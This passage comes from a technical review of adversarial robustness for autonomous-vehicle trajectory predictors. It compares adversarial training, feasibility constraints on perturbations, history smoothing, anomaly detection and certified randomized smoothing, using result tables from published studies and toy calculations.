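L_semi = −Σ g_lat log z_lat + (g_lon − z_lon)²

Here g denotes the labels from the unperturbed scene and z the encoder's values under attack. If the attack makes the encoder choose the wrong manoeuvre, the label loss gets a higher weight. The method thus assumes that the perturbed car is still performing the recorded manoeuvre. Jiao and colleagues argue that this holds because the perturbation is small.

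The three attacks tested had a displacement limit of 1 metre and no dynamic limits. The adversarially trained results in the table are averages over models trained against each attack.

| Dataset and training | Error under ADE attack (m) | Sideways error under sideways attack (m) | Error along the road under forward attack (m) | Clean ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1, none | 5.17 | 1.66 | 3.78 | 1.43 |
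| Argoverse 1, plain | 3.79 | 0.67 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Argoverse 1, SSAT | 3.51 | 0.61 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Argoverse 2, none | 4.52 | 1.27 | 3.17 | 0.79 |
| Argoverse 2, plain | 3.67 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| Argoverse 2, SSAT | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| ApolloScape, none | 3.93 | 1.54 | 3.42 | 1.78 |
| ApolloScape, plain | 3.68 | 1.15 | 3.05 | 1.87 |
| ApolloScape, SSAT | 2.90 | 0.41 | 1.26 | 1.87 |

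SSAT beats plain adversarial training under every attack. Jiao and colleagues say it reduces error by 32% to 73%, although the reduction under the ADE attack on ApolloScape is only 26%. SSAT increases error on clean data much more than RobustTraj does, raising ADE by 22% on Argoverse 1 and by 52% on Argoverse 2. Part of this increase occurs because the encoder loses some detail when it compresses the features.

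They tried to reduce this loss of accuracy on clean scenes with MixUp, which blends adversarial and clean scenes during training. On Argoverse 2, it lowered SSAT's clean ADE from 1.20 to 1.07 metres but raised its error under the ADE attack from 2.67 to 3.33 metres. Plain adversarial training has almost the same clean error but a higher error under that attack.

### Attacks that the model did not train against

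Jiao and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training depends on the attack goal, as Zhang and colleagues had feared. They trained separate models on Argoverse 1, each against one kind of attack, and then tested every model against all three kinds.

| Trained against | Method | ADE attack (m) | Sideways attack (m) | Forward attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
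| ADE attack | Plain | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| ADE attack | SSAT | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Sideways attack | Plain | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Sideways attack | SSAT | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| Forward attack | Plain | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| Forward attack | SSAT | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The concern was partly right, since plain training against sideways attacks reduces the error under forward attacks by only 16%. But plain training against forward attacks transfers very well. It gives a lower error under the ADE attack (3.33 metres) than training against the ADE attack itself (3.76 metres).

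The size of the training perturbations may explain this odd result. Jiao, Liu and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2023) lists a perturbation bound of 0.2 for the ADE attack and 0.3 for the forward attack, so the models trained on forward attacks may simply have been trained on larger perturbations. The supplement does not give units. If these are metres, the attacks stayed well below the 1-metre limit stated in the main paper, and a more thorough search might find perturbations that cause larger errors.

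Most of SSAT's improvement under forward attacks comes from compressing the features into separate parts rather than from the behaviour labels. The error is 2.66 metres with plain training, 1.49 with a version of SSAT that has no labels and is trained against the ADE attack, and 1.45 with full SSAT. The labels help more under the ADE attack, where they lower the error from 3.48 to 3.24 metres.

The supplement adds tests with a larger limit of 1.5 metres and two new objectives, the final error and the sum of absolute errors in each coordinate. SSAT again did better than plain training. Jiao and colleagues also report that it needs fewer adversarial examples, which would reduce the computation needed for training. All of these tests use PGD with a displacement limit, so they show that SSAT generalises to new objectives and perturbation sizes, but not to attacks constrained by a vehicle model.

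MixUp helps mainly after training against the ADE attack, where it lowers SSAT's clean ADE from 1.85 to 1.62 metres. After training against the other two attacks, the clean ADE is about 1.65 metres with or without it. Since no setting fully restores the original 1.43 metres, Jiao and colleagues suggest keeping both predictors on board and switching to the robust one only when the observed history looks suspicious.

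### Newer predictors

RobustTraj and SSAT remain the main examples of adversarial training for vehicle predictors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists both as defences for trajectory prediction, along with a method based on causal inference, and names no later adversarial training method. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues called research on countering these attacks "very limited" and tested a different defence, randomized smoothing. In *TrajRS*, a study of pedestrian predictors, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that heuristic defences often fail against more sophisticated, targeted attacks, and they pursue provable guarantees instead.

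The models trained this way, Social GAN, LaneGCN's feature extractor and AgentFormer, date from 2018 to 2021. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied either method to a newer vehicle predictor such as Wayformer or MTR, or to have trained one against attacks that leave the vehicle able to follow its original future trajectory.

The gains from adversarial training might be smaller on some newer models. In the *STEP* benchmark, Schumann and colleagues found that the robustness of undefended models depended on their architecture and on the size and diversity of the training data. ADAPT's architecture seemed to make it robust. When they attacked it with perturbations computed for other models and limited displacements to half a metre, its error stayed close to the clean level. In some cases the error fell below that level, perhaps because the attack also smooths the trajectories. Adversarial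 training has less error to remove from a model like this, but it might reduce clean accuracy just as much as it does for other models.

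## Whether the training examples need to be feasible

RobustTraj and SSAT train on perturbations with a displacement limit but no dynamic limits, so many of their training histories are probably ones that no car could drive. In the earlier AdvDO paper, Cao and colleagues had called realistic trajectories essential to improving robustness. (The same five researchers, with two others, later developed RobustTraj.)

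The argument for feasible examples is that other cars can only follow drivable paths, so a predictor will never receive an impossible history as input. Training it to fit impossible histories as well reduces its accuracy on ordinary ones and doesn't improve its predictions on the road. Training should therefore use only perturbed trajectories that a car could drive.

The first premise holds only if the AV's sensors and tracker are accurate. Errors of a few centimetres can imply impossible accelerations, so a deployed predictor receives some histories that no car could have driven. These errors are usually much less harmful than an attack.

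The second premise, that impossible examples cost clean accuracy, is an empirical claim. Only one published experiment seems to test it directly.

### Training on two kinds of attack

Cao and colleagues trained one AgentFormer model on examples from the search attack and another on examples from the Opt-init version of AdvDO, which lets the car's current state change. They used plain adversarial training, without RobustTraj's extra losses. They then tested both models, and a third trained only on recorded data, under each attack.

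| Training examples | Clean ADE / FDE (m) | Under search attack, ADE / FDE (m) | Under AdvDO, ADE / FDE (m) | Miss rate, clean / under AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 1.83 / 3.81 | 2.34 / 4.78 | 3.39 / 5.75 | 28.2% / 44.0% |
| Search attack | 2.69 / 5.82 | 2.72 / 5.76 | 2.81 / 5.92 | 37.8% / 42.2% |
| AdvDO | 2.38 / 5.03 | 2.42 / 5.25 | 2.54 / 5.21 | 35.1% / 36.4% |

The model trained on AdvDO examples beats the one trained on search-attack examples in every column, including under the search attack itself. Cao and colleagues say that AdvDO training increases robustness by 54%. They don't explain the figure, but it matches the share of the added error that training removed:

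(3.39 − 2.54) / (3.39 − 1.83) = 0.85 / 1.56 ≈ 54%

By the same measure, training on search-attack examples removed 37%. As a share of the total error under attack, the reductions are 25% and 17%.

Both kinds of training made the model much less accurate on clean histories. The clean miss rate rose by 9.6 percentage points with search-attack examples and by 6.9 points with AdvDO examples. On clean histories, 10.2% of the forecasts from the model trained on search-attack examples went off the road, about the same share as for the undefended model under AdvDO. Under the search attack, both trained models had a higher ADE than the undefended one. Even if every attack were AdvDO, training on AdvDO examples would lower the average ADE only if more than 39% of all histories were adversarial, and training on search-attack examples would lower it only if more than 60% were.

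A different comparison changes the picture. AdvDO adds 1.56 metres to the ADE of the undefended model, 0.16 metres to that of the model trained on AdvDO examples, and 0.12 metres to that of the model trained on search-attack examples. The two kinds of training thus made the forecasts about equally stable. The model trained on AdvDO examples has a lower error under attack because its clean error is 0.31 metres lower. This supports the premise that unrealistic examples cost clean accuracy, but not the claim that they fail to protect against realistic attacks. (Stability alone is a poor goal, since a predictor that ignored the history would be perfectly stable.)

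### Is infeasibility to blame?

Cao and colleagues suggest that the search attack's unrealistic trajectories led to "mode failure" in the model trained on them. They don't define the term, but they say the model's errors on clean data are worse than those under strong attacks. This is true of its FDE, which is 5.82 metres on clean data, slightly above the undefended model's 5.75 under AdvDO.

However, most of the search attack's trajectories passed the paper's own feasibility test. When it attacked the undefended version of AgentFormer that uses a map, only 10% of the histories broke the curvature limit. The share may have been different during training, but it would be surprising if a tenth of the examples caused all the extra clean error.

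The nuScenes limits that Zhang and colleagues published allow impossibly tight turns only at low speed. If Cao and colleagues used those limits, the infeasible histories may also come mostly from cars that are barely moving.

The two attacks differ in other ways that could explain the result. Search-attack histories lay further from the recordings and changed the car's influence on its neighbours more. This makes the recorded future a less suitable training target, whether or not a car could drive the history. Training a third model on the search attack with corrected limits would have helped to test this. But that attack added only 5 centimetres to AgentFormer's error, so training on it would probably have changed little.

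The RobustTraj experiments also count against a simple link between infeasibility and clean error. Plain adversarial training with no dynamic limits raised clean ADE by at most 0.70 metres, less than the 0.86 metres from search-attack examples, which do have dynamic limits. The comparison is rough because AgentFormer may have been trained differently in the two papers. Cao and colleagues call the AdvDO defence preliminary and report neither the number of inner search steps used in training nor any repeated runs.

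### Robustness over a larger set

The opposing view is that a predictor trained against a larger set of perturbations doesn't need separate training against the feasible ones. If F is the set of drivable perturbations and C is a larger set that contains it, then for any predictor

max_(δ∈F) L(P(X + δ), Y) ≤ max_(δ∈C) L(P(X + δ), Y)

The worst feasible perturbation can't do more harm than the worst perturbation overall, so a predictor trained to withstand the latter should also withstand the former. RobustTraj seems to show that this can be done with little loss of accuracy on clean trajectories. It used only a displacement limit in its search, and raised clean ADE by less than 3% at the 0.5-metre limit.

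The inequality is correct, but a low bound over C doesn't make a predictor good over F. The toy predictor shows why, where w is again the weight it gives to the car's apparent sideways velocity. For a car that changes lanes at 0.7 m/s, the worst average sideways errors are:

| Perturbations allowed | w = 1 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any within 0.5 m | 7.0 m | 2.8 m |
| Only those within the nuScenes jerk limit as well | 0.7 m | 2.4 m |

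Training against the larger set gives w = 0, which guarantees an error of at most 2.8 metres. Under feasible attacks the error is 2.4 metres, but the original predictor, with w = 1, would have had an error of only 0.7 metres. Training against feasible perturbations would have left w at 1.

The toy exaggerates the conflict, because it uses only the last two positions and can't tell a zigzag from a lane change. A network that reads all four positions can do so at least partly, and could then respond differently to each. The tests of Cao and colleagues under the search attack suggest that real predictors can go either way. These are the ADEs at the 1-metre limit:

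| Predictor | Recorded data only | Plain adversarial training | RobustTraj |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 3.34 m | 3.52 m | 2.21 m |
| Mini-AgentFormer | 4.61 m | 4.46 m | 2.51 m |
| Social GAN | 8.08 m | 8.66 m | 5.49 m |

Plain training against the larger set made two of the three predictors worse under this more constrained attack, much as in the toy example, but RobustTraj improved all three. Training with RobustTraj on the larger set of perturbations therefore also protected against the more constrained set, which is the best evidence that training examples don't have to be feasible.

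But the search attack is a weak test. AdvDO harmed predictions far more when both attacks had to respect the curvature limit, and Cao and colleagues did not test RobustTraj against AdvDO. AdvDO's permitted histories are also not strictly a subset of RobustTraj's, because AdvDO penalises displacement without capping it, although most of its histories probably stay within a metre of the recording.

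The inequality also applies to the true maximum over C, but training uses whatever perturbation the inner search finds, and RobustTraj's search takes two PGD steps. If these steps usually end in zigzags, the predictor may learn to discount zigzags but remain vulnerable to a smooth change of speed that the search never reached. Restricting the search to feasible perturbations would focus it on the cases that matter on the road, even if the larger set also contains them.

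### Futures that don't belong to their histories

A feasible history can still make a bad training example if it is paired with the wrong future. The adversarial examples in RobustTraj keep the recorded future. Cao and colleagues also score AdvDO against the recorded future, and do not mention changing it for training.

In the earlier example, an attacker gently speeds up a car from 10 to 11 m/s, leaving it 1 metre ahead of its recorded position. No ordinary car could get back to the recorded positions on time, so the predictor learns a transition from the training pair that never happens in real driving.

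The mismatch also affects the rest of the forecast. In the recorded future, the car is 59 metres beyond its perturbed position after 6 seconds. A real car that sped up the same way and then held 11 m/s would cover 66 metres. If the training data contained equal numbers of both, a predictor that minimised squared error would forecast 62.5 metres for each, which is 3.5 metres short for the real car. A feasible history paired with the wrong future might reduce clean accuracy more than an impossible zigzag would, because no real car drives a zigzag like that and the network could learn to handle it separately.

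Whether the recorded future is wrong depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a tracking error, the car was on its recorded path, so the recorded future is correct and the perturbed history does not need to be drivable. If it represents another driver's actual path, the history must be drivable and the future must change with it. Training on Opt-init examples pairs a drivable perturbed history with the unchanged recorded future, which is correct only if the perturbation is a tracking error.

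The Opt-end version of AdvDO would reduce the problem because it keeps the recorded future reachable, but Cao and colleagues do not report training on Opt-end examples.

Another option is to perturb the history and the future together, as Schumann and colleagues do in their attack. They did not train a predictor on the resulting pairs, but they list fine-tuning on perturbed data as future work. No published study appears to have trained a predictor on histories and futures perturbed together by an adversarial search.

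Such pairs would also need care, because the attack keeps the perturbed future close to the recorded path and so can favour futures in which the driver undoes the attack's change. A model trained on many of these might learn to predict that every car that speeds up will slow down again. Pairs from the concealed-collision attack would be worse, because they join almost normal histories to crashes. One alternative is to start from the perturbed state and run the vehicle model forward with the recorded future controls. In the example this gives the 66 metres that a real car would cover, but on a bend it could take the car off the road.

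### Feasible data without an attack

Feasible trajectories can also serve as ordinary extra training data. Cao and colleagues replaced AdvDO's attack goal with the random pushes that RobustTraj's augmentation also uses, and added the resulting trajectories to AgentFormer's training set. Clean ADE fell from 1.83 to 1.69 metres and FDE from 3.81 to 3.57 metres. The paper reports a 9% improvement in ADE, but its figures give about 8%.

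This is the clearest case of feasible examples making a predictor more accurate, and they take it as evidence that the trajectories are realistic. But the test has no control that applies the same perturbations directly to positions, without a vehicle model, so the gain may come from more varied data alone. They also don't report how the augmented model performs under attack. In RobustTraj, adding this kind of data barely changed that performance.

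The extra trajectories may also avoid mismatches between history and future. In RobustTraj, Cao and colleagues draw both from the enlarged dataset, so the vehicle model probably generates each trajectory as a whole. This is uncertain, though, because their formula for the push includes only the history. Adding random noise to the control inputs would produce drivable examples even more simply.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

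The most useful test would be to train the same predictor twice with RobustTraj, changing only which perturbations the inner search may use. One run would limit only displacement, and the other would also limit acceleration, curvature and tyre grip. Both models would then be tested on a feasible attack that neither had trained against, preferably one that keeps the original future trajectory reachable. If the model trained with only the displacement limit matched the other both under this attack and on clean data, feasible examples would be unnecessary. If it did worse on either, the additional limits would be worth their extra computation.

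Training on the attack without dynamic limits could also raise clean error because that attack is stronger. A third run could control for this by tightening that attack's displacement limit until it adds no more error to the undefended predictor than the feasible attack does. Any remaining difference in clean accuracy would then more likely come from infeasibility than from attack strength.

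## Smoothing, detection and certified bounds

Some defences do not require searching for adversarial examples during training. A predictor can smooth the histories it receives, flag suspicious ones, or average its forecasts over random noise. These methods need less computation than full adversarial training, and averaging over noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee. However, smoothing and detection rely on adversarial histories looking different from ordinary driving, and feasibility constraints reduce that difference.

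### Smoothing the history

Because adversarial trajectories change acceleration so often, Zhang and colleagues smooth the histories, replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

s′ᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 3

Smoothing reduces a zigzag from 30 centimetres on either side to 10, and leaves the positions of a car driving straight at constant speed unchanged. The formula does not specify how to smooth the newest position, which has no later neighbour. This matters because predictors rely heavily on that position.

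Suppose the smoother leaves the newest position alone, and the predictor is the earlier toy model, which extends the last two positions in a straight line. If the attacker can shift each position sideways by half a metre with no other limits, the attack is undrivable, and smoothing cuts the worst average shift of the forecast by 31%, from 7.0 to 4.8 metres. If the attacker must also respect the nuScenes jerk limit, the attack is drivable and its perturbations are already fairly smooth. Smoothing then cuts the worst average shift by only 13%, from 0.74 to 0.64 metres.

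The ApolloScape tests assumed an attacker who knew about the smoothing and computed gradients through it. Smoothing in both training and use particularly helped FQA, because that model depends mostly on the last two positions. Combined with random augmentation, this smoothing lowered error under attack by 26% and raised clean error by 11%, as reported earlier, although RobustTraj later did much better in tests by Cao and colleagues. Smoothing also worked against the attack that faked braking by making a car's speed fluctuate.

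Adding the smoother to a trained predictor without retraining was less successful. Error under attack fell by 13%, but clean error rose by 28%, because the predictor had not been trained on smoothed histories.

### Detecting an adversarial history

Smoothing only the histories that look adversarial can limit that cost. Zhang and colleagues tried two detectors. The first flags a history if the variance of its acceleration over time exceeds a threshold. The second is a support vector machine that classifies histories by the size and direction of their acceleration. They fitted both detectors to recorded trajectories and randomly perturbed copies, so neither needed examples of the actual attack.

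The variance rule worked better. It caught 88% of adversarial 3-second trajectories but also flagged 27% of normal ones. Smoothing only the flagged histories reduced error under attack by 12% and raised clean error by 6%. Those changes are roughly what would be expected from the detection rates, since 88% of 13 is about 11 and 27% of 28 is about 8.

A false alarm rate of 27% is tolerable only if the AV responds mildly, for example by smoothing the flagged history rather than braking. If one history in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for every correct one.

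The 88% may also be optimistic, because the attack as described doesn't try to keep the variance below the threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could add it to the existing limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.

Tighter feasibility constraints should weaken this detector even if the attacker doesn't know about it. A jerk limit caps how much the acceleration can change between samples. Under Zhang and colleagues' published limits, the acceleration along the road can change by 8.4 m/s² in half a second on ApolloScape, but by only 2.0 m/s² on nuScenes. If the acceleration alternates between two values that far apart, its variance is 17.7 m²/s⁴ on ApolloScape and about 1 m²/s⁴ on nuScenes, so a threshold that catches the ApolloScape attack could easily miss the nuScenes one.

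Some harmful histories have no variance in acceleration. In the earlier example, a car speeds up at a steady 0.5 m/s² for two seconds, and a constant-speed predictor's average error reaches 4.25 metres against the recorded future. Smoothing moves the middle positions of that history by only 4 centimetres. However, much of the error comes from sensible extrapolation, so the histories that are hardest to detect may also be the ones where it is least clear that the predictor has made a mistake.

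Some attacks are designed to be harder to detect. Yin and colleagues present their curvature constraint as a way to make adversarial trajectories smoother and therefore stealthier. *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) argues that earlier adversarial trajectories differ so much from human driving that an AV's anomaly detector can easily identify them, and it proposes a stealthier attack.

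A detector that also considers the road and the surrounding traffic might do better. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, take a network trained for trajectory prediction, freeze it, and use its 128 internal features to describe each scene. They build two detectors on top of it:

- *With examples of attacks.* An encoder compresses the features to 32 numbers. Training makes the numbers for normal scenes similar to one another and different from those for adversarial scenes, and a support vector machine then separates the two groups.
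- *Without examples.* An autoencoder learns to compress the features of normal scenes to 10 numbers and reconstruct the history from them. Four of the numbers describe driving behaviour, much as in SSAT. If the reconstruction error is large, the detector flags the history.

They tested both on Argoverse 1 and 2 and report significantly better detection than several baselines, including for kinds of attack missing from the training data. But the attacks used PGD to search for either a large average error or a large sideways error, so the results are not evidence that detection works on attacks generated through a vehicle model. An autoencoder trained on ordinary driving should reconstruct gentle acceleration well, so it should miss an attack that consists of gentle acceleration.

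Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *A Novel Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Method on Adversarial Attacks for Autonomous Vehicles*, also try to detect attacks without labelled examples. Schumann and colleagues write that this method could keep an AV from being misled. But even a perfect detector would leave the AV without a good forecast for the flagged car, so the AV would still need a fallback.

### Averaging over random noise

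Randomized smoothing leaves the observed history as it is and averages forecasts instead. If f is the original predictor, the smoothed predictor is

g(X) = E[f(X + ε)],  ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In practice, the AV adds N different noise samples to the history, makes a forecast from each noisy copy and takes the average. Schumann and colleagues use N = 20.

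An adversarial perturbation often exploits a spot where a tiny change in the input moves the forecast a long way. Averaging the forecasts over nearby inputs reduces the effect of such a spot. It leaves the toy predictor's forecast unchanged, because noise to the left and right cancels out. This is desirable, since a defence should preserve a sensible response to a change in speed.

Schumann and colleagues compare two kinds of noise. Position noise moves each observed position independently. Control noise changes the acceleration and steering inputs, and a vehicle model turns the result into positions. They set the control noise so that the position error it builds up over the history roughly matches σ. For acceleration, this gives

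σₐ = σ√3 / (√(H³) Δt²)

where H is the number of observed positions and Δt the time between them. With 12 positions a tenth of a second apart, as in the earlier left-turn tests, and σ = 0.25 metres, σₐ is about 1 m/s². Position noise of the same size implies random accelerations of about 60 m/s², so the predictor would be averaging over histories that no car could drive.

The tests used Trajectron++ and ADAPT on L-GAP, a dataset of left turns in a driving simulator, and rounD, a dataset of recordings from German roundabouts. The attack perturbed past and future control inputs together, so the original future stayed reachable. On rounD, Schumann and colleagues also trained predictors on noisy histories, drawing new noise in every pass through the data.

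These are the average displacement errors in metres with σ = 0.25 metres, the smallest noise level tested:

| Predictor and noise | Clean | 0.25 m limit | 0.5 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Roundabouts** | | | | |
| Trajectron++, none | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| Position, evaluation only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.610 | 2.708 |
| Control, evaluation only | 0.533 | 2.822 | 3.025 | 4.880 |
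| Position, training and evaluation | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.251 | 1.724 |
| Control, training and evaluation | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, none | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| Position, evaluation only | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.563 | 1.644 |
| Control, evaluation only | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.552 | 0.569 |
| Position, training and evaluation | 1.174 | 1.185 | 1.173 | 1.206 |
| Control, training and evaluation | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
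| **Left turns** | | | | |
| Trajectron++, none | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| Position, evaluation only | 0.471 | 0.637 | 0.833 | 2.020 |
| Control, evaluation only | 0.637 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, none | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Position, evaluation only | 1.420 | 1.617 | 1.958 | 2.723 |
| Control, evaluation only | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.558 | 1.428 |

The largest gain is for Trajectron++ on roundabouts. With control noise in training and evaluation, its error at the 1-metre limit falls by 83%, from 6.335 to 1.104 metres. Part of the remaining error may not be a mistake by the predictor, because the attack lets the car end up almost a metre from its recorded path.

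The same setting more than triples clean error, from 0.116 to 0.376 metres. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the method improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings", although Schumann and colleagues name Trajectron++ on roundabouts as an exception in the body of the paper. The extra 26 centimetres may matter little to a planner, but smoothing lowers average error in this case only if more than about 5% of histories are adversarial.

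The abstract's claim holds for the other three combinations of predictor and dataset if the right kind of noise is used. With control noise at evaluation, ADAPT's error at the 1-metre limit falls by half on left turns while its clean error stays the same, and both errors fall on roundabouts. Trajectron++ also keeps its clean accuracy on left turns with position noise, but its error at the 1-metre limit falls by less than 2%.

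Badly chosen noise can make predictions much less accurate. Position noise at evaluation almost triples ADAPT's clean error on roundabouts. Noise of 1 metre is often even worse. When added to the controls at evaluation only, it raises the error of Trajectron++ on roundabouts at the 0.25-metre limit from 4.989 to 10.604 metres. Across all noise levels and settings, smoothing lowered the error under attack in only 56 of the 108 cases, so a developer would have to test each predictor to find a setting that helps.

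In the most successful case, Trajectron++ on roundabouts at the 1-metre limit, training matters more than averaging. The error is 4.880 metres when control noise is used only at evaluation, compared with 1.104 metres when the model has also trained on it. This training is random augmentation with histories from a vehicle model. When the predictors train on the noise, control noise also works better than position noise for both of them under attack. This is some evidence that drivable training examples are better, but it isn't conclusive, because Schumann and colleagues caution that the two noise levels may not be comparable, and they don't test the retrained models without averaging.

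### Did the attack account for the smoothing?

A defence can look strong merely because the attack was designed against the undefended model. Schumann and colleagues call their attack white-box, but they don't say whether they computed its gradients through the averaged predictor.

Their results suggest that the attack either did not account for the averaging or optimised poorly through it. In 15 of the 108 cases, the smoothed predictor's error was lower under attack than on clean histories. Most of these differences are tiny and could come from the random draws. But with position noise of 1 metre on left turns, ADAPT's error falls from 6.576 metres on clean histories to 5.716 under attack at the 1-metre limit. A working search for the largest error should not end with a lower error than the clean history it started from. With control noise of 0.25 metres, ADAPT's error also drops from 1.558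 to 1.428 metres when the limit doubles from 0.5 to 1 metre, even though the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

AgentFormer's random codes caused the same difficulty for PGD. An attacker could get around it by averaging the gradient over many noise samples or by reusing the same samples in every step. Until someone runs such an attack, the errors in the table are best read as lower bounds on the errors an informed attacker could cause.

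### Guarantees within a radius

A certified radius R is one for which a stated guarantee has been proved to hold for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R, however the attacker finds it. The norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all positions. A radius of 1 metre therefore covers four positions that each move by half a metre, or one position that moves by a metre.

*TrajRS*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, certifies pedestrian predictors in this way. Call a forecast safe if its error against the true path is at most s. Add Gaussian noise to the history many times, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy leads to a safe forecast. An attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, all the unsafe histories lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift, and p drops to

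Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays at or above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is no more than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.3 metres and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.38 metres. Because p is an estimate, Zhang, Jin and colleagues replace it with a lower confidence bound. This limits the radius to about 0.73 metres, even if 1,000 out of 1,000 noisy copies are safe.

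They apply this to two definitions of safety. "Robustness for the optimal prediction" requires only the best of K forecasts to be safe. "Robustness for all possible predictions" requires every forecast to be safe, although the algorithm checks for only 99% of them. The second definition is closer to what a planner needs, since the planner has no way to identify the best forecast.

For one pedestrian in the ETH/UCY data, they report these radii under the stricter definition, in metres:

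| Safety threshold s | Trajectron++ | MID | AgentFormer | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | none | none |
| 3 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 5 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The thresholds are loose. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 metres during the 4.8-second forecast, so a forecast that the person will stand still has an average error of 3.6 metres and would count as safe at s = 4.

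Smoothing had little effect on clean accuracy in some models and a large effect in others. On ETH/UCY, noise of 1 metre lowered Trajectron++'s best-of-20 ADE from 0.29 to 0.26 metres but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to 0.59 metres.

The certificate also guarantees only that at least half of the noisy copies still lead to safe forecasts after an attack, not that the single path passed to the planner is safe. Because safety depends on the true future, an AV can't compute the certificate while driving, but developers can use it to test predictors in advance.

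An AV could compute a different kind of bound as it drives, since the calculation doesn't involve the true future when the model returns one path. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to pedestrians in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), two years before Schumann and colleagues described it as new to trajectory prediction. The 2024 method takes the median of the noisy forecasts for each predicted coordinate. Under any perturbation within R, that median stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the original noisy forecasts, which are roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles when R equals σ.

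Smoothing barely affected the accuracy of the main model, EqMotion, whose FDE rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The bound allowed a worst-case FDE of 2.07 metres. PGD moved the original model's forecast by more than 2 metres in one scene but could not push the smoothed forecast outside its bound. The method needs 100 forecasts per prediction, which took less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

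But R was only 0.1 metres, spread over nine observed positions, or 3 centimetres each if all nine move by the same amount. This is useful against small tracking errors, but most attacks on vehicle predictors permit half a metre or more.

### What the radius covers when the road user is a car

Both certificates cover every set of shifted positions within R, whether or not anyone could move that way. This is less of a problem for pedestrians, who can stop or sidestep almost at once, than for cars.

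Under the nuScenes jerk limit, the largest sideways bulge allowed on a straight road has a norm of 0.42 metres, so a certificate needs at least that radius to cover it. The same radius also covers moving only the newest position by 0.42 metres, which implies about ten times the permitted jerk. With the toy predictor, drivable sideways perturbations move the forecast by at most 0.74 metres on average, but the worst perturbation within the radius moves it by 4.2 metres. A bound that holds for every perturbation within the radius has to allow for 4.2 metres, even though no car could cause that shift under the jerk limit.

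A planner that respected such a bound would leave far too much room around every car. The certificate can also fail altogether for a predictor that performs well on every drivable history, because undrivable histories lead to unsafe forecasts.

Certifying control inputs would avoid much of this. If the noise changes acceleration and curvature, and the smoothed function includes the vehicle model, the same formulas give a radius for the controls. The vehicle model then generates every history within that radius. Schumann and colleagues' control-based predictor already has this form, but they compute no bounds for it and leave open whether the guarantees would be tight enough to be useful.
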